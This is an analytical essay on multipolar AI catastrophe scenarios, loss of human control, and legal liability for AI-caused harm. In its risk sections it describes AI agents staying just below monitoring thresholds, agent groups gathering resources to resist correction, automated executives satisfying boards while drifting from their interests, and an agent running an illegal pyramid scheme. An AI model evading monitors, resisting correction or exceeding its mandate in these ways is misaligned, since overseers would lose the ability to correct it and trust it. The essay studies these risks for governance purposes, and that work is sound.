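The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that powerful composite systems become ungovernable because of competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front choose the route, but different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop that friend alone.

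Critch's main example is an imagined economy that he calls the production web. Competing firms sell software that advises managers and soon replaces them. Companies that keep human managers decide more slowly and lose business. Automated companies increasingly trade with one another because they can close deals faster, until a group of them in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing can supply everything the group needs. Regulators cannot follow what is happening. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to bring a case under competition rules based on consumer welfare. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives do not include human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

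Critch then changes the steps but reaches the same ending each time. Software replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate themselves instead of losing business to digital currencies. In another version, countries with strict rules relax them because countries with looser rules are booming. Critch compares competition to a control loop because it rewards companies that automate and eliminates those that hold back. If a government shut down one company, another would take its place. He therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as making individual AI systems care about human survival.

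Another of his stories is about two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically if they detect an attack. In the other, people decide, but they have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. In both versions, a false alarm leads to a war that kills everyone, so keeping a human in the loop adds no protection if the human has to follow the same rule as the machine.

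These stories explain the idea well, but they are weak evidence that the outcome is robust. Critch chose the ending and then found several routes to it, and another writer could just as easily invent routes that end with a treaty. He also points out that such processes can be beneficial, and he supports a proposal to have private regulators compete to find good ways to make AI safe.

### Harms without an accountable maker

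In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) include the production web in their classification of the ways AI could harm a whole society. They sort cases by who made the technology and what the makers expected or intended.

| Type of risk | Makers of the technology |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is primarily accountable |
| Bigger than expected | A group that expected no major effect on society |
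| Worse than expected | A group that expected a major effect but no substantial risk |
| Wilful indifference | A group that expected harm but did not intend it |
| Criminal weaponisation | A group outside government that intended harm |
| State weaponisation | A government that intended harm |

"Diffusion of responsibility" has a third meaning here, distinct from the psychological and formal ones. It means only that no company, army or other unified group is mainly accountable for the technology. Critch and Russell's real-world example is the 2010 flash crash, in which trading programs from many firms interacted. People repaired the damage afterwards, but Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible.

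One of their fictional examples is closer to existing technology than the production web. A free program predicts whether a person is likely to be arrested within a year. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of whom then steal because they cannot find work. The police use it to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and news of the arrests leads the program to rate unemployed people as even more likely to be arrested. No one runs the whole loop. The example shows how a harm can grow without an accountable maker, but it doesn't show that the harm would be ungovernable, because a legislature could still forbid employers to use such predictions.

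Critch and Russell explain the production web in four steps. AI spreads while it is useful. Competition then leads institutions to hand decisions to AI and to deal with other automated institutions, which are faster. People cannot agree on when to slow down. Once the automated companies can supply one another, they have no commercial reason to protect people. The argument needs this last step to explain why the system drifts towards harm. Critch and Russell compare the process to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find hard to regulate, and to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees.

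### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason for the drift, one that does not require companies to form a closed loop. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions run on human work and thought. This second form of influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, cannot neglect them completely.

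If AI does the work that people do now, they lose much of the influence that work gives them. AI may also make institutions better at harmful things they already have an incentive to do. For example, a media company that profits from holding people's attention could use AI to hold it for longer. Problems in one area then spread to others, as when companies that have grown rich through automation lobby for weaker regulation. In the end, people may not have enough resources to survive, even if no AI system ever disobeys anyone.

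Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies. A general strike, which would once have forced the government to negotiate, now hardly affects production or tax receipts. Citizens can still use their votes to claim a share of the new wealth. But according to this argument, the right to vote is less secure once those in power no longer depend on voters for anything else.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) represents this kind of scenario as a flowchart in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and involving many agents. It also suggests that societies would have to do much of the risk management after the technology exists, through how they adopt AI and whether they meet the needs of people who lose their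 incomes. In that case, the outcome depends as much on welfare policy as on the properties of AI.

### Many small harms, many limited agents

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. A disturbance begins in one place, spreads through connected systems and grows through feedback until it passes a threshold. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission makes little difference but the combined effect may be irreversible.

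She illustrates it with an imagined world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals attack power grids through household devices, and people change their behaviour because they assume someone is watching them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An election regulator, a security agency and a labour ministry might each consider its own part of this manageable, with nobody responsible for how the parts interact.

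This version supports only part of the ungovernability argument. It explains how divided responsibility could let danger build up, but it ends with society breaking down. The production web and gradual disempowerment instead end with a system that works well but no longer serves people, which is the kind of system that outsiders would be unable to correct.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if artificial general intelligence first appeared in a network of limited agents, without anyone deciding to build it. By this they mean the ability to do any task that humans can routinely do. For example, an agent that receives a request for a financial report asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combines the results. None of the four could write the report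 alone. As agents become easier to connect, such networks might cover more and more tasks. A better program for dividing up work could suddenly increase their abilities, and people might not notice at once.

The researchers call this patchwork AGI. Part of their case was that individual models had large gaps in their abilities, and they cited evidence that most could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. The best models now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so general intelligence may well appear in a single model first. But cheaper, specialised agents could still do much of the work, and many interacting general agents would raise the same oversight problem.

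### Losing control without an opponent

Most discussions of AI catastrophe concern a single AI system, or copies of it, with goals that conflict with ours. The first International AI Safety Report, published in 2025, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people stop exercising meaningful oversight of AI systems, perhaps because they trust the systems too much or cannot keep up with them.

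The ungovernability argument resembles the passive kind, but it can apply even if every owner oversees their own AI carefully. Chin and colleagues summarise the 2026 report as describing loss of control in terms of AI systems operating outside human control. But a hundred fishing companies could have AI systems that obey them perfectly and together empty the sea. Nobody would control how many fish remained, even though every company still controlled its own system. Chin and colleagues allow for such cases by asking who has control and at what level. People might keep control of their food supply without directly controlling the AI systems that manage it, or lose that control even though every system follows its instructions.

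A hostile AI is hard to stop because it resists, but finding and switching off every copy would end the danger. Stopping any one of the fishing companies would be easy, but its competitors would catch the fish instead. A safety test that examines a single model for deception would also not reveal what many honest models do together.

The two dangers can combine. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a group of agents could acquire enough resources to resist attempts to correct it. People would then face something much like a single hostile AI, even though nobody had built one.

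### Whether anyone needs to see the whole

Of the four premises, the need for knowledge, authority and prediction has the best support. Control theory proves versions of it for simple systems, and the outages at AWS and on the Iberian grid showed what can happen when one of the three is missing. But many systems work well even though nobody understands the whole. When a poor harvest raises the price of wheat, bakers use less and farmers plant more, and none of them needs to know how bad the harvest was elsewhere. In other systems, called polycentric, several bodies make decisions independently and adjust to one another. Villages along a river may each set their own fishing rules and settle disputes as they arise, without a ministry to plan the catch.

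Tomašev and colleagues want to use markets in this way to govern AI agents. Suppose many agents share a database, and some fill it with near copies of existing entries, which makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. A fee that rose with a new entry's similarity to existing ones would discourage this, without anyone having to predict what each agent would write. An agent would pay a lot for an entry that was 95 per cent redundant and little for one with new information.

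However, someone has to notice the problem and have the authority to impose the fee. Prices carry information only about things that people pay for, and nobody in the production web pays for the oxygen it uses. Markets and polycentric arrangements can replace a central planner, but dealing with harms to outsiders still requires someone with the knowledge and power to change the rules.

Limiting a system is also easier than steering it. The futures exchange halted its part of the flash crash with a simple price rule. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar circuit breakers for AI agents. If transactions rose suddenly, these might first increase the cost of acting for a few agents and then, if necessary, pause all but essential activity.

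The premise is therefore more plausible if it requires only that someone can recognise when a system is becoming dangerous and stop it safely. This makes ungovernability harder to establish, because recognising danger takes much less information than planning a better course. However, circuit breakers work best against sudden failures, and the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might take decades and never produce a spike that would trigger one.

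### How information and authority are divided

Having more companies could make a system harder to understand because each company sees a smaller share of it. If *n* companies all trade with one another, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 trading relationships, and each company sees only its own *n* − 1, or 2/*n* of the total. That share is 20 per cent with ten companies and 0.2 per cent with 1,000.

But many companies may get their AI from the same supplier. Jedlička observes in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that seven large technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research. If one supplier's models ran a third of a large number of companies, about 56 per cent of trading relationships would involve at least one of its customers. The supplier could in principle observe all of these relationships, and could suspend the agents of a third of the companies at once.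 Concentration in the supply of AI can therefore offset the effect of having more companies.

AI can also help people use the information, as it helped the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring which agents deal with each other to detect tightly connected groups whose abilities are growing quickly. They expect agents would learn to stay just below any fixed limit, so they recommend keeping some triggers secret, as financial auditors do. They also discuss having weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones, but say this needs more research.

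Access to records does not guarantee understanding. OpenAI could monitor its own agents but did not foresee the attack on Hugging Face. A company that supplies an AI model may read its customers' messages and still not know that their factories are polluting a river. It also cannot suspend copies of the model that people have downloaded and run themselves.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful one, because people can record and regulate what passes between agents more easily than they can interpret a model's internal workings. This is plausible for a designed marketplace in which every agent has a registered owner and limited access to the outside world, but much less so for agents that meet on the open internet. The researchers also recognise that central monitoring creates a new danger, since whoever captured it could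 disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

There is good evidence that knowledge and authority are divided in many existing systems, including power grids and teams of AI agents. Whether the spread of AI will divide them further is uncertain, because it depends on who supplies the AI and what records suppliers have to keep.

### Whether companies and governments would cooperate

Other AI researchers challenged the production web scenario in the comments on Critch's post. They asked why an automated chief executive that really served its shareholders would let them die. It could warn the board, and it could work as hard to secure food and air for the shareholders as it did to build factories. If it did neither, it would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the remedy would be to make individual AI systems more faithful to the people they serve. The researchers also argued that governments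 would have AI advisers to warn leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. A few powerful countries could then force companies to slow down, and would have strong reason to do so.

Critch answered that each board might knowingly weaken its own control. At first the automated executive consults the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that it will serve the board's wishes less well, but the board goes ahead because competitors are doing the same. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down together, but none wants to do so alone, and competition law may hinder an agreement. Critch put the chance of human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more from a race of this kind between cultures, and at most about 3 per cent from a takeover by a single system. These were personal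 estimates, and he said they had fallen over the previous three years.

The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Critch was willing to call an executive fairly well aligned if it kept its board satisfied under competitive conditions. His critics replied that an AI system that keeps people satisfied while moving further from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. On their usage, the production web contains misaligned components, so it does not support the claim that a system with no broken parts could cause harm.

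How much a company loses by continuing to serve people is also a question of fact. Suppose a company's growth rate is proportional to the share of its income that it reinvests. Most companies reinvest 99 per cent, while one reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. When the others have grown 10,000-fold, it will have grown about 6,900-fold (10,000^(95/99)). Its share of the economy will have fallen by less than a third, so spending a little on people would not put it out of business.

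But this includes only the financial cost, and Critch was mainly concerned about time. If one company can close a deal in a minute and another has to wait a day for its board, the slower company may lose nearly every deal. Boards could reduce the delay by setting limits in advance and reviewing a sample of decisions later. So the disagreement depends largely on how much speed a company must give up to keep effective control, which neither side measured.

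Even faithful AI systems might fail to prevent a disaster if they were bad at bargaining. In one version of the war story from the same discussion, AI advisers sincerely but wrongly persuade each government that an automatic threat of retaliation will keep it safe. One critic replied that an AI capable enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should be able to foresee such an obvious risk. This reply is reassuring only if governments can tell whether a system is that capable before they rely on it.

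Commercial pressure can weaken oversight, as it did at Uber, and organisations do not always share what they know in time, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Tomašev and colleagues describe how commercial pressure could also weaken safety in a market for AI agents. Safety checks add cost and delay, so safer agents would lose customers unless buyers were willing to pay more for certified ones.

Cooperation has also succeeded. Critch and Russell themselves give the example of lead in food, which can slowly damage people's mental health even though nobody could detect it in a single meal. Food companies compete, but regulators test products and the problem is now under control. The argument holds only if cooperation fails for long enough that the system can no longer be stopped. Past failures show that this is possible, but not how likely it is.

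### Whether people could still resist

Nothing like the production web exists today. Chip factories, power stations and data centres still need people to build, supply and repair them, so people could in principle shut down any AI system that depends on these facilities. The premise that outsiders could not correct the system therefore rests on scenarios and analogies.

"Unable" can also mean unwilling to accept the consequences. Governments have the power to close every oil well, but billions of people would go without transport and heating. Similarly, in the best ending that Critch and Russell imagine for the production web, people shut it down and then face decades of economic hardship and perhaps famine. The argument depends on how quickly reliance on AI increases the harm that stopping it would cause, and whether people recognise the danger while that harm is still bearable.

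Jedlička doubts that people would wait so long. He criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing feedback that worsens the harm while largely ignoring feedback that would slow it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many workers whose jobs are now at risk are highly skilled and so may be better able to organise.

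Jedlička also argues that resistance could begin before the technology arrives. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take over may act strongly enough to change whether and how companies develop it. He calls such a turning point a "social singularity". He expects different outcomes in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ, which makes it less likely that people worldwide will gradually lose power in the same way.

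The historical examples are less encouraging than they first appear. Jedlička acknowledges that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed their work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this source of bargaining power. They also assume that governments with AI-enhanced security forces could contain a revolt. Regional differences may not help either if, as in one of Critch's stories, countries with strict rules fall behind and then relax those rules.

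Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power and delay change for decades. He also concedes that although societies have often escaped harmful technologies, the societies we know about are the ones that survived, and people might still permanently lose control to machines more intelligent than they are. He adds that early choices can become hard to reverse. In 1846 the British parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over track width, and each new line built to a standard makes it more expensive to choose another. If dependence on AI grows in a similar way, resistance is most likely to succeed early, while companies and governments still need the people who resist.

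## Legal liability when no party controlled the outcome

A court can order someone to pay for a harm without finding that they could have stopped it. What that person must have controlled or foreseen depends on the kind of liability:

| Basis of liability | What the defendant must have controlled | What the defendant must have been able to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Their own precautions | The general kind of harm |
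| Employer's liability for employees | The employee's work | Nothing, though the employee's own wrong may depend on foresight |
| Product defect | The making or supply of the product | Nothing personally, though courts consider foreseeable uses |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Whether to carry on the activity | At most, that the activity was dangerous |

None of these requires control over the whole system.

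### Negligence and the duty to ask

People are negligent if they fail to take the care that a reasonable person would take against a foreseeable harm. Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened, so here too the vendor and the integrator could hardly argue that they couldn't have foreseen it.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, under which a precaution is due if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a second check on everyone who has waited two hours would cost the hospital $200,000 a year and prevent a $1 million injury every two years on average. The check would prevent an average of $500,000 in harm a year, which is more than it costs, so leaving it out would be negligent.

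But the vendor knows how often the model underrates sick patients, while the hospital knows how long low-scoring patients wait, and the calculation needs both figures. If neither had reason to ask the other, a court might find that each took reasonable care, and the woman would lose her case. Or the court could decide that a reasonable hospital would ask for the vendor's error rates before setting its staffing. Negligence law can therefore require people to combine what they know, but only where a reasonable person would have thought to do so.

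### Employees, agents and chatbots

The hospital, as the nurse's employer, would be liable if she had been careless, but she carefully followed a reasonable procedure. If the hospital replaced her with an AI agent that decides which patient to see next, it would have no employee's wrong to be liable for, because the agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong. The patient would have to show that the hospital itself was careless in choosing or supervising the agent.

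In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) warns that companies would have a strong incentive to replace doctors and lawyers with AI if doing so freed them from liability for mistakes. He argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar result under ordinary negligence law. The airline's chatbot had told a passenger he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, but the airline's policy required him to apply beforehand. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that the passenger should have followed a link to the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments, found that the airline had not taken reasonable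 care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. The decision does not bind other courts.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier reports that the court did not accept that users can check the answers, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". He thinks the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it holds, because tests found mistakes about 10 per cent of the time. His estimate of 16,000 wrong summaries a second assumes that every Google search produces a summary.

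Neither company chose the false statements, but each chose to publish whatever its program produced, and that was enough. Both cases are simpler than the hospital's because, in each, one company ran the program and presented its output to the public. A case against Workday, which sells recruitment software, also involves the employers who used its screening tool. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that a US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that the tool acted as an agent of those employers. If that theory succeeds, Workday could be directly liable as well as the employers.

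### Dangerous things and their keepers

In England, a person who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for any injuries it causes, however strong the cage. The keeper chose to keep the tiger, even though they did not control it during the attack. Courts and legislatures usually reserve such strict liability for things that remain very dangerous even when people take great care. A triage model probably does not qualify, since an emergency department without any triage would be more dangerous.

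Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose a more graduated approach based on medieval English animal law. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how they sort AI systems by risk and by whether someone can answer for them. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, with low risk and a clear owner. A system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner who can be liable. A freely copied model that gives bad coding advice is like a fox, which people mostly tolerate. Dangerous systems with no one to answer for them are like wolves.

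Farrar describes the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario. By the framework's own test, however, OpenAI's agents were closer to escaped pit bulls, because they had an identifiable owner. The framework also does not specify how to classify low-risk systems with different owners that are dangerous in combination.

### Software as a defective product

Product liability may offer the injured woman a better claim than negligence, because she would not have to show that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets new liability rules for products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. These rules could cover her case if the hospital is in the EU and the vendor first sells its model after that date.

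The Directive counts software as a product. The preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, says this includes cloud software and that AI providers count as manufacturers. Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover a mistake in an e-book. A court would more likely treat a wrong risk score as a malfunction of the program that produced it than accept an argument from the vendor that the score is only information.

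A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning and its foreseeable effects when people use it with other products. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, they must also consider any failure to do so. That helps the woman, since the purpose of triage is to find patients who cannot wait. The vendor can reply that no triage method finds every such patient and that its model performed as well as promised. The existence of a better model would not by itself make this one defective. The woman could therefore lose even under a rule that does not require proof of fault.

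The danger may lie in the combination of model and alarm. If the integrator sold the two together under its own name, it would be the manufacturer of the combined product and liable for defects in its design. The vendor could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the integrator's design, not the model. The hospital's thin staffing is not a product, so the Directive does not make the hospital liable for it. But a manufacturer whose defective product contributed to the injury cannot reduce what it owes the woman by pointing to the staffing.

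Manufacturers also cannot escape liability just because the software changed after they sold it, provided that it was still under their control. Matthias's elevator company could not defend itself by arguing that its software had learned the faulty behaviour. The executive who missed his meeting would still receive no compensation, because the Directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss.

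A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This makes foresight relevant again, although the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what this manufacturer knew. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports, however, that Finland will continue to exclude this defence.

The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once the woman has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant documents, such as its test results. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. The vendor may rebut these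 presumptions. They help claimants who cannot examine how a system works, but they do not make a reasonable error rate a defect.

### Where the new rules are in force

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

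Delay matters to victims because one private party normally cannot sue another under a directive until their country has passed a law to implement it. Until then, national courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can. An injured person may also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Products on the market before 9 December stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disputed whether those cover software. Many people harmed by AI in the next few years will therefore not benefit from the new rules.

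### Laws about AI and fault

The new Directive does not cover claims that someone used AI carelessly. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains that the proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. That could have helped the woman sue the hospital as well as the vendor. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. It formally withdrew the proposal that October, so fault-based claims still depend on national law.

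*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in October 2026. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the act mainly tells companies how to build and use AI safely, rather than setting out who pays an injured person.

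Under a narrower California law, AB 316 (now Civil Code section 1714.46), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and other people's share of the fault.

The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which the forbidden defence had succeeded. Business groups opposed an earlier version of the bill because they feared it might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, but the final text protects such evidence. In the hospital case, the vendor could not defend itself by saying that the model made its own decision, but it could still argue that no reasonable vendor would have foreseen the harm. Part of Matthias's argument therefore still holds in California, since a machine's unpredictability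 can help its maker's defence if it made the harm unforeseeable. Plaintiffs must also still prove every element of their case.

Foreseeability is also central to California's lawsuit against OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state sued on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's decision not to stop the test after the alarm of 27 June may become important evidence. It is less clear that section 1714.46 applies, because it refers to harm to the plaintiff, which in this case is the state.

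### Dividing the bill

When several parties are liable, the law also determines how much each one pays. Suppose the woman's loss is $1 million and a court finds the vendor 30 per cent at fault, the integrator 50 per cent and the hospital 20 per cent, but the integrator is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole sum from the vendor or the hospital, which must then try to recover the others' shares. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share, so she receives $500,000.

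The difference between proportionate liability and joint and several liability grows with the number of contributors. If 1,000 companies' purchasing agents each caused a thousandth of a loss, proportionate liability could force the victim to sue all of them to recover the full loss. Joint and several liability avoids this but could ruin a company that contributed very little. Neither rule creates liability, because a court must first find each defendant liable.

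Under the EU Directive, companies can be jointly and severally liable, and one that pays can generally seek a contribution from the others. However, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek a contribution from that firm. Suppliers may also agree among themselves who will pay, but this cannot limit what an injured person can claim from them under the Directive.

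*Benavides v. Tesla* is an example of proportionate liability. In 2019 a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system went through a junction in Florida and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The driver had already settled with the victims and was not on trial.

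The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Like the participants in the experiments on shared control, the jury blamed the human more than the machine's maker, but Tesla's total bill was still almost twice the victims' entire loss.

### Crimes without a guilty mind

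Criminal law is harder to apply because most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as an intention to cause harm or a conscious decision to run a serious risk. If no one at the hospital had a guilty mind, a prosecutor cannot establish one by combining four people's innocent contributions.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI agents that hire people through online job platforms. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to register a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. The user never intended a crime, the developer did not expect one, the workers may think they are doing ordinary jobs, and the law does not recognise the agent as having a mind.

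The law already deals with human criminals who use unwitting helpers. In an old English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder. Under this "innocent agent" rule, responsibility passes from the person who did the act to the person who arranged it. In Krook's example, it passes to an AI system, which no court can convict.

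An agent may commit a crime beyond the one its user intended. Krook argues, citing a 1985 decision, that users are generally liable if they foresaw that the agent might commit a larger crime of the same kind. But the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is no longer enough by itself, though a jury may treat it as evidence that someone intended to help with the further crime. The gap in English law may therefore be wider than Krook suggests.

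The gap is narrower in other respects. Some crimes require only recklessness, and a developer who had seen an agent break the law in tests and released it anyway might be reckless. Organisations can also commit crimes without a guilty individual. Under a 2007 British statute, an organisation commits corporate manslaughter if a gross failure in how it runs its activities causes a death and its senior managers played a substantial part in that failure. Legislatures can create offences that require no guilty mind, such as the water pollution offence discussed earlier.

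Krook proposes strict criminal liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers where AI causes public harm. The proposal seems especially unfair to workers. In another of Krook's examples, an agent plans a terrorist attack and pays different people to buy fertiliser, a backpack and tickets to a sporting event. Someone who buys a backpack for a stranger has almost no control over what follows. Convicting that person would create a moral crumple zone and give the people who design or deploy the agent little reason to change it.

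### Legal personality for AI

If the law treated an AI system as a person, victims could sue it directly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need not depend on whether the system is conscious. It describes legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can divide up as they need. For example, they could let people sue an AI system without giving it a vote.

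Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and harms someone years later. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell if the owner is in another country or hidden behind several companies. A court could similarly seize an AI system's money or halt its software. They also cite the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 without anyone claiming that it was conscious.

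Opponents of legal personhood for AI agents worry that those who profit from AI would use it to avoid liability. A company could give its agent $10,000, let it cause $1 million of damage and tell the victim to sue the agent. Requiring minimum capital or insurance would help, but a legislature could impose either requirement on the owner without making the agent a person.

The argument for legal personality is therefore strongest when there is no owner. Even then, a ship is valuable and can be in only one place, whereas software may own nothing and can have copies in several countries. The river also still needs human guardians to act on its behalf, despite its legal status. Legal personality might help compensate victims of a wealthy ownerless agent, but it would not make the agent deserve blame. Requiring every agent to have a registered and insured owner would prevent much of the problem.

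### Whether payment settles the moral question

Compensation might close a responsibility gap if the problem is that victims bear losses nobody answers for. Victims can receive money without anyone taking responsibility. New Zealand has a public scheme that pays for many medical injuries regardless of fault and bars most lawsuits for compensation over them. The EU Directive also lets countries use compensation schemes when no one is liable or the liable company is bankrupt.

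Whether the patient is owed more than payment and an honest explanation depends on whether somebody wronged her. If all four parties in the hospital acted well, that may be all she can fairly ask for. Her family may still want someone to suffer for it, which is Danaher's retribution gap, but they are not owed that. If the manager had ignored a doctor's warning, however, the family could also reasonably expect the manager to admit the mistake and apologise.

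Compensation can make it harder to learn whether anyone was at fault. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, and the public never got a full account of what particular managers had known. A trial can force a company to disclose records and answer questions, but trials are slow and many injured people cannot afford them. A no-fault scheme compensates more people sooner, but the public needs a separate inquiry to find out what went wrong.

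No-fault schemes also have limits. New Zealand's scheme excludes injuries that result solely from decisions about how to allocate resources. If thin staffing alone had caused the woman's long wait, she might not qualify.

### Harms too large to pay for

Liability is also supposed to make people more careful. It can do this even when it doesn't depend on fault, because a company that has to pay for every accident has a reason to prevent those that cost less to avoid than to compensate. But this incentive is limited, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

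Suppose an AI company is worth $50 billion, and each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that its system will cause a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss to society is $5 billion a year (0.001 × $5 trillion), but the company's expected loss is only $50 million (0.001 × $50 billion). Society would benefit from a safeguard that removed the danger for $1 billion a year, but fear of liability would not persuade the company to buy it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. A disaster that killed everyone would lead to no lawsuit, so the company's expected liability for it would be zero.

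Compulsory insurance would help somewhat. If the company had to insure itself for $500 billion, a fair premium would be about $500 million a year, only a tenth of society's expected loss. An insurer might require better safeguards before offering cover, but it might also refuse to insure a risk it could not estimate.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages in smaller cases to make companies pay for the larger disasters they risk. Suppose the company has a one in ten chance each year of causing a minor accident that reveals the same danger. To cover the part of the disaster that the company could never pay for, a court would have to add about $49.5 billion, nearly everything the company owns, to the damages for each minor accident. The proposal works better if these accidents are more frequent or the possible disaster is smaller. Courts would also have to estimate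 the chance of something that has never happened, and American constitutional law limits how far punitive damages can exceed a victim's actual loss.

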